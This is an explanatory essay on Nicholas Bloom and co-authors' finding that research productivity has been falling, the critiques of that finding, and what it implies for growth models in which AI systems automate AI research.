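# Nicholas Bloom on declining research productivity and its bearing on AI-driven growth

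## How Bloom and his co-authors measured research productivity, and what they found

Nicholas Bloom is an English economist at Stanford University who studies why some firms and countries get more out of their workers and machines than others, and what makes productivity grow. His main contribution to the debate over artificial intelligence and economic growth is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which reported that it takes more and more researchers to keep technology improving at the same pace. Some people expect AI to take over research and set off growth far faster than anything on record, and others doubt it. Both sides use the paper, because the gain from adding many artificial researchers depends on how quickly research gets harder as it advances.

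Bloom holds the William D. Eberle chair in economics, according to Stanford University's *Nicholas Bloom*, and co-directs a programme on productivity and innovation at the National Bureau of Economic Research in the US. According to his business-school profile, Stanford GSB's *Nicholas A. Bloom*, he completed a doctorate at University College London in 2001, worked on business tax policy at the UK Treasury and as a consultant at McKinsey, and joined the London School of Economics in 2003 and Stanford in 2005. Most of his research concerns management, and he has helped collect data on how more than 10,000 firms are run. He also writes on innovation, information technology and remote work, and he won the Frisch Medal in 2010 for work on how large uncertainty shocks, such as the September 11 attacks, affect the US economy. In *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed,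 Bloom (2026) credited the study of research productivity mainly to his co-author Charles I. Jones, whom he called "honestly the key driver of that idea", and said that his own name comes first only because the order is alphabetical. Jones had made the economy-wide version of the argument in 1995. The other two authors are John Van Reenen and Michael Webb.

### The measure

Economists usually gauge technical progress by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. When TFP rises, an economy produces more with the same workers and machines, and growth theory credits the gain to new ideas in a broad sense. The paper rests on one identity:

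growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as growth divided by research effort, which is the effective number of researchers. They tested whether research productivity stays constant, as assumed in a long line of growth models, including Paul Romer's of 1990. In symbols, the assumption is Ȧ/A = αS, where A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A its growth rate, S the number of researchers and α a constant. If it holds, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at 2% a year forever, and a government that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate.

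An "idea" in this framework is a proportional improvement. Adding 100,000 transistors to a chip was an enormous advance in the late 1970s and would count for nothing now, so the authors count percentage gains. That choice matters for how one reads the result. Researchers may well be making as many discoveries as ever while each one adds a smaller percentage. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the working-paper version, conceded that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" (The main results for chips, crops, diseases and listed firms are the same in the 2017 and 2020 versions. The later one adds some further checks.)

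Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, for which they use the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the money could have paid for. They start from spending rather than a headcount because firms and governments publish spending figures more often, and because researchers differ in ability.

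Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort by dividing spending by a wage rather than a price index. Wages rise as technology improves, so the same thousand researchers cost more every decade, even after inflation. Dividing growth by inflation-adjusted spending would therefore show research productivity falling even if those thousand people sustained constant growth for ever. Using the wage removes this false decline. It also makes some allowance for talent. If laboratories hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and so add less to measured effort.

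Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge a weakness in their wage series. More people go to college than used to, so the average graduate may be less able than in 1960, and the pay of a researcher of constant quality may have risen faster than the series. In that case, research effort has grown less than it seems. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) reran most of the results with an extra 1% a year of wage growth, and again with GDP per person in place of the wage. The declines in research productivity shrank by about a percentage point a year but remained large. They also count twice as many researchers as twice the effort, though some researchers will duplicate each other's work. Allowing for duplication also makes the declines smaller, but doesn't turn them into increases.

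### Moore's law

In 1995 Jones observed that American growth had stayed roughly level while the research workforce grew much larger. Defenders of constant research productivity reasonably replied that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, and researchers may spread out across them. If the number of researchers rose from ten thousand to a hundred thousand while the number of products rose from a hundred to a thousand, there would still be a hundred researchers per product. Each product could then keep improving at a steady rate with a team of constant size, but national totals would not show this. To test this explanation, Bloom and his co-authors had to follow individual technologies, and their best case is the computer chip.

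Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which corresponds to continuously compounded growth of 35% a year. Bloom and his co-authors treat that rate as constant from 1971 onwards, so if progress has slowed lately, research productivity has fallen by more than they estimate. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world and divided the total by the wage. Effort in 2014 was 18 times its level in 1971.

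The rest is arithmetic. In 1971 one unit of effort went with growth of 35%; in 2014 it took 18 units to get the same 35%. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold in 43 years, or about 6.8% a year, and at that speed it halves roughly every ten years. Had it stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have pushed the growth of transistor counts above 600% a year. (In his 2026 talk Bloom put the number of chip scientists at "about doubling every three years". That must be a slip, since an 18-fold rise over 43 years is a doubling about every ten.)

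Measuring the research behind Moore's law requires judging how much of each firm's research to count. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so much of its later spending presumably went on other things. When Bloom and colleagues weighted every firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, the estimated fall in research productivity shrank to 8-fold. When they instead counted all the research of specialised chip firms but halved the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms making products such as memory chips, the fall was 26-fold. They also report falls near 350-fold for Intel alone and for Intel with its rival AMD, but these figures deserve little weight because they mostly reflect Intel's growth from a tiny firm, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, into a giant.

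Even 8-fold is far from constant. If the whole range is wrong, the most likely reason is missing data from the early 1970s, because overlooking much of that period's research would exaggerate the rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues tried to guard against this by including firms that have since faded from view, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. The 2020 version also runs the calculation with the semiconductor industry's TFP growth instead of transistor counts, lagging research spending by five years. Using the two alternative wage series in the appendix, they find that research productivity measured this way fell by 4.4% to 4.6% a year between 1975 and 2011.

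### Crops and medicine

Chips might be a special case because a whole industry has pushed the technology unusually hard. Farming is a very different field, and American agencies have kept good records of it. Bloom and his co-authors took the yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, smoothed them to reduce the effect of weather, and used their growth over the following five years as the output of research. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing around 1.5% a year.

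They measured effort in two ways. The narrow measure covers research on the seed itself, meaning cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad one adds crop protection, which includes herbicides and pesticides. The results of Bloom and colleagues for 1969 to 2009 are these:

| Crop | Rise in effort, seed research only | Fall in research productivity | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Fall in research productivity |
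|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | 52.2-fold | 5.3-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | 18.7-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | none (a rise of about 1.7-fold) |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

Yield growth slowed in the crops where research productivity fell by more than research effort rose. Effort on corn seeds, for example, rose 23-fold, while corn yields grew less than half as fast at the end as at the start. Cotton yields were growing nearly three times as fast by the end, a larger increase than the modest rise in effort on the broad measure. Cotton on the broad measure is the only case in the authors' summary of results where research productivity rose.

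The crop figures are less precise than they look. Sources for how private seed companies divided their spending among crops exist for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and Bloom and colleagues filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between those years. They found no direct breakdown by crop for private spending on crop protection, so they averaged three related series, one of them based on sales. The broad measure, which produces both the smallest declines and the cotton exception, therefore depends most on guesswork. The appendix gives smaller declines for agriculture as a whole. With the same two alternative wage series, research productivity falls by 2.4% to 2.7% a year counting American research between 1970 and 2007, and by 4.5% to 4.7% a year counting the world's research between 1980 and 2010.

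Bloom and his co-authors measure research productivity differently in medicine because life expectancy does not grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. For medicine they therefore divide the health gains in each period by research effort, whereas in other fields they divide the percentage growth rate by research effort.

They did this first for drugs, counting the new compounds that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Between 1970 and 2014, the pharmaceutical industry's research effort rose 9-fold while approvals showed little trend. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then recovered somewhat, and by 2014 it was down 5-fold. However, counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough and lumps all illnesses together.

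For single diseases, they measured progress in years of life saved, multiplying the share of deaths that the disease causes, the years of life lost in a typical death from it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. Data on spending by disease are scarce, so instead of using the wage method, they measured research effort by counting either all scientific publications on the disease or only those that report clinical trials. The results differ greatly between the two counts. For all cancers between 1975 and 2006, research productivity fell 1.2-fold by the first count and 4.8-fold by the second. For breast cancer the declines were 8.2-fold and 22.6-fold, and for heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, they were 5.3-fold and 25.3-fold.

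The output is the same in each pair, but publications on cancer increased by a factor of 3.5 and clinical trials by a factor of 14. The data don't show which is the better measure of research effort, and a reader who prefers publications could fairly say that research productivity for cancer as a whole held nearly steady over those three decades.

For both cancer series, research productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people; by 2006, the figure was just over one. The overall decline for cancer is small because productivity was low at both the start and the end of the period. Bloom and his co-authors interpret this as a sign that in some fields ideas get easier to find for a while before they get harder, which qualifies what their title, "Are Ideas Getting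 Harder to Find?", suggests.

### Firms and the whole economy

Bloom and his co-authors say that three kinds of technology cannot represent a whole economy, so they turned next to Compustat, a database of the accounts of US listed companies. They started from 15,128 firms that had reported research spending since 1980. Company accounts contain no count of ideas, so they used the growth of a firm's sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per employee, averaged over a decade. The reasoning behind using sales growth is that a firm with a better product or process tends to expand until its sales per worker are back in line with other firms', so its advantage shows up in its size.

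The main sample includes only firms that appeared in at least two consecutive decades with positive growth in each. That left 1,712 firms for the sales measure. Among the 469 firms tracked across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Among the 149 present in all four, productivity fell 40-fold. Across all samples and measures, the decline averages about 9% a year. The declines are slowest on the sales-per-employee measure, at between 4% and 8% a year.

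Excluding decades in which a firm shrank could bias the result, so Bloom and his co-authors also tried keeping those firms in and counting any growth below 1% as 1%. Research productivity among firms tracked over three decades then fell 7.9-fold. Results varied widely between firms. About 12% of the three-decade group raised their research productivity, and fewer than 5% saw it change by less than 1% a year in either direction.

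Many things besides new ideas affect a company's sales, and Bloom and colleagues consider this evidence less precise than the case studies. Listed firms that report research are also unrepresentative, since they are mostly large and often in manufacturing. The 2020 version therefore adds a second sample from the US Census Bureau, which Bloom worked on at Stanford's secure data centre. It covers about 1,300 manufacturers over four censuses from 1982 to 2012, including private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones. It also includes a direct count of the scientists and engineers doing research, which avoids the wage problem. In the published abstract, Bloom and colleagues still describe research productivity as "declining sharply" across industries, products and firms.

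Research productivity could still be constant across the whole economy even if it falls within every technology, because new technologies might keep growth going, as steam was followed by electricity, the combustion engine and then the semiconductor. Economists couldn't detect this by studying a single product, but they can with national totals, because if growth came entirely from new kinds of product, the right comparison would be between all research and all growth.

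For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors compare TFP growth in each decade with national spending on "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Almost all of the fall comes from the rise in effort. The slowdown in TFP growth, which gets far more attention, contributes less than a factor of two. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, the slowdown contributed nothing, but research productivity still fell 1.7-fold.

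TFP growth recovered so strongly during the "new economy" of the 1990s that research productivity rose slightly before resuming its fall. Bloom and colleagues also find that the American decline is about as large or larger when they count researchers abroad. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 3.4-fold after 1981.

At a decline of 5.1% a year, research productivity halves in a little under 14 years. The United States would have to double its research effort about that often to keep TFP growing at the same rate.

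## Whether the evidence shows that ideas are harder to find

Few economists dispute Bloom and his co-authors' figures, but many dispute that they show ideas are getting harder to find. Matt Clancy, a researcher at the Institute for Progress in the United States, reviewed the responses in an essay for the OECD and found broad agreement that steady percentage gains in technology have needed more and more research. To conclude that ideas have become harder to find, one also has to accept that percentage gains are the right measure, that new fields have not made up for ageing ones, and that growth is slow because ideas are scarce, not because firms use them poorly.

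### Percentages or absolute gains

The economist Brad DeLong (2017) asked in *Should-Read*, a short note on the working paper, why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Clancy's OECD essay uses a simplified example to show why the choice of benchmark matters. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That is growth of 1.5% when an acre yields 100 bushels and 1% when it yields 150. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth but didn't change when measured in bushels.

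Switching from growth rates to absolute gains matters more the further a technology has advanced, because it multiplies the latest result by the total improvement since the start. Crop yields have roughly doubled, so the 52-fold fall that Bloom and his co-authors found for corn seed research would become about 26-fold. If American TFP grew by 2% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, it roughly quadrupled, and the 41-fold fall for the whole economy would become about 10-fold. For chips, the number of transistors doubled every two years for 43 years, an increase of about three million times, so the number added per researcher rose roughly 165,000-fold. DeLong's objection therefore shrinks the decline for corn and the economy but reverses it for chips, where hardly anyone would accept the absolute count as a sensible measure of a researcher's output.

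Using percentages also has a theoretical justification. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, imagines a cook who invents one recipe a year. That is 10% growth when the world has 10 recipes and 1% when it has 100, though the cook is as inventive as ever. Standard growth models allow for this, he argues, because in them a fixed quantity of real resources (researchers plus their equipment) yields a fixed number of new ideas. Those resources grow with the economy. Suppose a field spends $20 million a year when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million when they earn $80,000, all after inflation. Bloom's method counts 1,000 researchers both times. But if half the money goes on equipment, each scientist has four times as much equipment in the later year. In the models, this extra equipment is just enough for a constant research effort to produce constant percentage growth.

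Bloom and his co-authors tested that prediction, and it failed. The result is real but narrower than their title, as they partly acknowledged when they suggested asking instead whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A writer at the blog Nintil concludes that science may be doing as well as it ever has and that the models are wrong. Clancy defends the use of percentages on the simpler ground that people have come to expect computers that get twice as fast every few years and incomes that rise by a few percent, and keeping that up takes ever more work.

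Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object instead that Bloom and his co-authors divide each year's growth by the number of researchers working at that time, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and gradually loses its value. Bloom and his co-authors do allow a delay of about five years for crops and in one version of the chip results. A longer delay would probably make little difference, because if research effort grows at a steady rate, moving the whole series back by twenty years lowers the first and last figures by the same proportion and leaves the measured decline unchanged. The loss of value is harder to dismiss, since part of today's research may only replace knowledge that has gone out of date. Growth would then still require more research, but for a reason other than new ideas being harder to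 find.

Researchers also pursue goals that the chosen measures miss. A pest-resistant crop can save a farmer money on pesticide without raising the yield, and chip firms care about energy use as well as transistor counts. Clancy accepts this and calculates how much effort would have had to shift to such goals for research productivity to have stayed constant. Research effort on corn rose roughly 6-fold to 20-fold, so the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. In semiconductors, the share aimed at packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Some effort surely shifted to other goals, but not that much.

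The Nintil writer tested whether the chip result depended on which firms were counted. One version covered only TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, and the suppliers of chip-making equipment. Research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. But Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015 and that of its rival AMD only 2.4-fold, yet between 2016 and 2020 AMD's chips became six times faster on one test while Intel's became 1.5 times faster. AMD was catching up and may have learned from Intel, but part of the measured decline in research productivity could still reflect one large company becoming bad at research rather than ideas becoming harder to find across the industry.

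### Whether new fields make up for old ones

Guzey and Rischel, two critics cited in Clancy's OECD essay, argue that progress consists mostly of inventing new kinds of technology. People built cars instead of breeding ever faster horses, and telephones and the internet made many journeys unnecessary.

Bloom and his co-authors had anticipated this objection with their figures for the whole economy. Two of their other measures don't depend on a particular technology either. One counts years of life saved, whether by antibiotics, chemotherapy or gene therapy. The other is based on firms, which will move to new products when old ones stop being profitable. Research productivity fell on both measures, though less clearly for cancer.

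Bloom made the argument to the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2020 interview, *Nicholas Bloom on Management, Productivity, and Scientific Progress* (Conversations with Tyler). He thought it obvious that each field eventually slows down, but said data were needed to tell whether enough new fields arrive to compensate. In the United States since the 1950s, he said, they have not. Cowen asked how anyone can tell a new field from an old one, given that a Tesla is a wheel plus electricity and that genetics goes back to Mendel. Bloom replied that better batteries had made electric cars practical, and suggested looking for patents that cite little earlier work. Cowen's question raises a problem for any attempt to sort fields into old and new, but not for the national figures, which do not depend on that distinction.

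National figures have a different weakness because TFP also changes for reasons unrelated to invention. Clancy points to work by Dietrich Vollrath, who traced much of the American slowdown since 2000 to causes such as consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less. These causes could explain some of the fall in research productivity in recent decades, but most of the fall since the 1930s comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort.

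The pattern also appears outside the United States. Boeing and Hünermund repeated the company analysis for a broad sample of German firms that do research and for listed Chinese firms. Clancy reports that research productivity fell about as fast in Germany as in the United States and much faster in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa studied the period from 1996 to 2015 and found declines in manufacturing in Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Their results for information services were more mixed, and German research productivity in that sector was higher in the second decade than in the first. Research productivity rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was too small to be statistically significant. Clancy also describes a 2020 master's thesis in which Besiroglu found that the number of computer vision researchers had grown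 about tenfold without progress visibly speeding up.

### Whether slow growth means few ideas

All this evidence measures the supply of ideas indirectly, through later changes in yields, sales or TFP. If a seed company breeds a better variety but farmers don't plant it, yields stay flat and the research looks unproductive. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines separately how research turns into patents and how patents turn into growth.

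They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of American private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. They found the same gap as Bloom and his co-authors: growth in sales per worker was roughly flat while inflation-adjusted research spending nearly tripled. But patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, it obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. They also tested whether firms were producing fewer patents than their research would predict. Only two of the 18 versions of this test, which used different measures of research and of patents, showed a clear long-run decline.

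The choice of firms affects the result. Among listed companies, the group that Bloom and his co-authors mainly used, patents per research dollar ended lower than they began. Listed companies' share of American patents also fell, from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30%. A study confined to listed firms or to manufacturing, as both of Bloom's company samples largely were, therefore misses a growing part of American invention.

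Fort and colleagues then compared patents with growth. In the late 1970s, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster. By 2012 to 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. Patents predict just over a quarter of the sales growth of patenting firms between 1977 and 2017. Growth not accounted for by patents, firm size or firm age, however, rose until the early 1990s and then declined. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping their ideas from rivals, but they have not shown this.

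Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, patent law changes, and many patents are trivial. To account for quality, Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other firms, as well as "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Citations per research dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell, but ended above their starting level. If the average patent had come to represent less of an advance, one would also expect the link between patents and growth to weaken, but it didn't. Fort and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the ideas that matter most for growth may never be patented.

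A larger difficulty is that this test counts patents, whereas Bloom's measures percentage growth relative to research effort. In Romer's model, constant research effort sustains constant growth only if each researcher produces more and more new ideas, in proportion to the stock that already exists. Patents per dollar could therefore rise 1.5-fold while research productivity in Bloom's sense fell. Fort and colleagues find that the growth rate of the total patent stock did rise over the period, but to contradict Bloom it would have to have risen as fast as research effort. (Their use of consumer prices instead of wages to adjust spending doesn't explain the different results. Skilled wages rose faster than prices, so dividing by wages would make patents per unit of research rise even more.) They provide good evidence that American firms haven't become worse at producing patents, but much weaker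 evidence that a given percentage improvement takes no more research than it used to.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied the productivity of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018. They reasoned that if research productivity in firms were falling by 8% to 10% a year, managers ought to have noticed and cut back, yet research spending kept growing. In their estimates, a firm that doubled its research had TFP about 0.7% higher a year later in the first period and about 1.3% higher in the last. Assuming, as is common, that research loses 15% of its value each year, the return on an extra dollar of research stock rose from 8.8% to 23.5%. The TFP estimates were similar when the economists used only the variation in research that tax credits would predict, which makes it less likely that the results only reflect firms spending more when they expected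 to do well.

Ando and colleagues' explanation is that research has become more effective for everyone, including competitors, so a firm's innovations go out of date sooner. They reached this conclusion partly by ruling out more expensive research, higher interest rates and a few other causes, and partly from signs that firms cut their own research when rivals do more. In the later version of their abstract, they say that this faster obsolescence reduces what research contributes to productivity growth. If they are right, their findings and Bloom's can both be true, because one firm's gain is partly another's loss. Research can earn each company more while the economy gets less growth from the same effort.

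Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) offer another account. Using American patent applications from 1968 to 2019, they estimate that researchers' productivity has grown by about 1% a year, and that the scarce input is research capital, such as laboratories and equipment, which researchers can't easily do without.

Measures of science itself mostly point towards decline. Clancy notes in an OECD essay that before the 1970s nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to discoveries less than twenty years old, compared with about half more recently. Papers and patents increasingly cite older work. The variety of phrases in the titles of scientific papers, a rough sign of how many topics scientists are working on, grew for most of the twentieth century but has shrunk since 2005. The number of papers per author has held steady or risen slightly, but that is weak evidence against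 decline if the average paper now contributes less. None of these measures counts ideas, and it isn't clear what such a count would be.

The claim that percentage growth takes more research than it used to has held up in every test that uses Bloom's measure. No one has established that researchers themselves have become less able to produce ideas, and the patent evidence counts against it.

### The stagnation debate

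The paper appeared during a debate over why rich countries have grown more slowly since about 1970. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, holds that the most life-changing inventions, such as indoor plumbing, are behind us. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen also blamed the exhaustion of easy gains, but he expected growth to recover eventually. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee expected digital technology to bring plenty of new gains. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Bloom and his co-authors said that both sides were too concerned with how many ideas remain. They compared ideas to oil, which forecasters kept predicting would run out while drillers kept finding more at greater expense. In their view, the cost of the next idea and how much a society will pay for it are what matter.

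Harder ideas don't by themselves imply stagnation, because research effort can grow fast enough to make up for them, and for most of the last century it nearly did. Bloom told Cowen that technical progress in Britain was about 0.1% a year between the Romans' departure and 1750. If difficulty were all that mattered, growth should have been fastest in the distant past, when little had been discovered. Rising difficulty alone also doesn't explain why growth slowed around 1970, because research had been getting harder since at least the 1930s. Something else must have changed around then. Perhaps research effort stopped growing fast enough, institutions got worse, or firms became slower to take up new technology.

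This has practical consequences for "progress studies", a loose movement of writers and researchers who want to understand and speed up progress. Many of them have concentrated on government science funding and peer review. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that they should look at markets instead. It draws on research by Decker and colleagues, who found that individual American firms' productivity was growing about as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of the loss of dynamism in American business to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. Neither the essay nor the research it cites establishes why this has happened, but possible causes include market power, regulation and poor access to finance.

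### What governments could do about it

Bloom gave Cowen several reasons for the decline in research productivity. Scientists take longer to train because there is more to learn; an economics doctorate that used to take four years now takes six, often after two years as a research assistant. More projects need teams from several fields. Regulation, some of it worthwhile, has made laboratories more expensive to run. Bloom then added a reason he was embarrassed to have forgotten, the fall in the American government's share of research and development funding from about two-thirds in the 1960s to about one-third now.

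The change matters because of spillovers, the benefits that research brings to people who didn't pay for it. A firm considers only its own profit when deciding how much research to do, but other firms also learn from the results, so the market supplies less research than would be worthwhile for society. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, reports a baseline estimate by Jones and Summers that research returns 67% a year to society, far more than most investments. Bloom thinks the gap is widest for basic research, because companies lean towards developing products, while public agencies fund work of broad scientific interest. He therefore wanted larger budgets for the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funders of basic science and medical research, and had few complaints about how such agencies choose projects.

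Cowen was not convinced that governments were to blame. He said that ideas cross borders and worldwide public spending on research has gone up, so American science should have benefited. Scientists' pay had also been rising, which is odd if their work is worth 5% less every year. He thought that research had shifted from work that benefits everyone to work that benefits the company paying for it. Bloom conceded that counting the whole world's research makes the puzzle harder. He answered that knowledge spreads best among people who work near one another. He also suspected, though he had no figures, that newer spenders such as China and India put more of their money into defence.

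If markets are the problem, public money for research would still do some good, since patents are still associated with faster growth in the firms that own them. It would do less good than the 67% figure would lead us to expect if companies have become worse at learning from each other. Tax credits also look weaker in that case. They seem to make the firms that receive them more productive, but some of that gain comes at the expense of rivals whose products become obsolete, so the country gains less than the firms do. Training more scientists or admitting them from abroad has the same limitation, unless they take what they know to firms that have fallen behind. Stronger competition and fewer obstacles for new companies would address the problem directly, and would be worthwhile even if Bloom is entirely right about research.

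## What falling research productivity implies if AI does the research

Economists who model AI-driven growth mostly take the measured decline in research productivity as given and ask whether research effort could grow fast enough to offset it. Human research effort can't grow very fast for very long, because people take decades to raise and train. AI researchers are software, so a company can add more by buying chips or making each one cheaper to run.

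### The growth equation

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones introduced in 1995, drops Romer's assumption of constant research productivity and lets it fall as technology advances:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

As before, A is technology and S is research effort. β (beta) is the percentage by which research productivity falls when A improves by 1%, so it measures how fast research gets harder. λ (lambda) is the percentage by which research output rises when effort at a given time rises by 1%. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

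For growth to stay steady, effort has to rise just fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty. λ times the growth of S must then equal β times the growth of A, so:

steady growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

With American research effort growing by 4.3% a year, λ at 1 and β at 3, the formula gives technical progress of about 1.4% a year, close to the actual average of about 1.5%. (This agreement doesn't test the theory, because the estimate of β comes from the same figures.)

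In this theory, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. Suppose a government doubles research effort once, on top of its usual growth. The rate of technical progress doubles at first, but every advance makes the next one harder, and growth falls back to its old rate. If β is 3, the level of technology ends up about 26% higher than it would have been.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For the American economy, they get 3.4 in the 2017 working paper, and 2.5 and 2.6 with the two alternative wage series in the appendix, so 3 is a fair round figure. For Moore's law they get 0.2 every time. The working paper's estimates range from 0.9 to 1.8 for listed firms and, excluding cotton on the broad measure, from 2.5 to 7.2 for crops.

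The figure for chips is only 0.2, even though research productivity fell faster there (6.8% a year) than in the economy as a whole (5.1%), because transistor counts grew by 35% a year and 6.8 divided by 35 is 0.2. Economy-wide, the slightly slower fall in research productivity came with growth of only about 1.5% a year. Chip research became less productive so quickly because firms kept increasing their research effort and chips improved enormously, not because each improvement made the next one much harder. Bloom and his co-authors suspect that firms kept investing because so many other industries wanted better chips.

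### When better AI means more researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the technology it works on is AI software itself. Let A stand for the software's efficiency, meaning how much research work a given stock of chips can do, and let C stand for the stock of chips. Research effort is then C × A, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes this substitution in Jones's equation, which becomes:

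growth rate of A = α × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the stock of chips stays the same, growth depends on whether λ or β is larger. When β is above λ, growth slows as A rises, because difficulty increases faster than the workforce. When they are equal, growth is constant. When β is below λ, every improvement adds more research capacity than the extra difficulty takes away, so growth keeps accelerating. In the equation, A then reaches infinity in a finite time, although Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since some limit would intervene first.

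Estimates from Bloom and his co-authors imply that growth would slow for the whole economy but speed up for chips. With λ at 1, a doubling of A cuts its growth rate to a quarter if β is 3, the estimate for the economy, and raises it by 74% if β is 0.2, the estimate for chips. Growth speeds up only if λ divided by β exceeds 1, and this ratio is about a third for the economy and about 5 for chips. The choice of λ makes little difference to either result, because lowering λ also lowers the estimate of β. When they set λ at 0.75, the yearly decline in research productivity for the whole economy shrank from 5.3% to 4.1%, almost in proportion.

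Neither ratio applies directly to AI software. β depends on the units of A, and in this feedback loop A has to measure how much research work the software can do. TFP and transistor counts don't measure that. TFP also averages over farms, hospitals and restaurants, where progress may be slow for reasons that don't apply to software. If doubling the transistors on a chip makes it less than twice as useful, then β for usefulness is higher than 0.2.

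Some economists have therefore estimated the ratio from the history of AI itself. Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on their work. The paper, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates that AI would advance ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research, the ratio stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress.

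But the margins of error are wide. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and their range for computer vision goes as low as 0.73. A newer estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is only 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion in that paper's model also requires a second ratio, for research that makes AI more capable rather than cheaper to run, to exceed 1. The estimated chance that both ratios exceed 1 is only 49%, though that is much higher than the economy-wide β would suggest.

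They also leave out things that AI researchers would need besides their own labour, such as computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already learn a good deal from very small experiments, but some methods that work at a small scale may fail at a large one.

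The equation also leaves out training time. It assumes that an improved AI starts work on its successor at once, but a large training run can take three months or more. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, A cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however big the improvements are, though it could still grow faster than exponentially. Developers can also shorten a round by improving a model after its main training run.

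### Fast progress without a feedback loop

Even if β is well above λ, technology can advance quickly as long as something else keeps research effort growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue along these lines in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI's total is similar to the human total, they expect the combined total to rise sharply and produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

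If Bloom's economy-wide figures held, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly 900 times the world's present research effort by the end of the decade. A century of growth at 1.5% a year makes technology about 4.4 times better. With β at 3, keeping up the same growth rate would then take almost 90 times as much research, and growing ten times faster would take ten times more again. The total would be higher if AI researchers duplicated one another's work.

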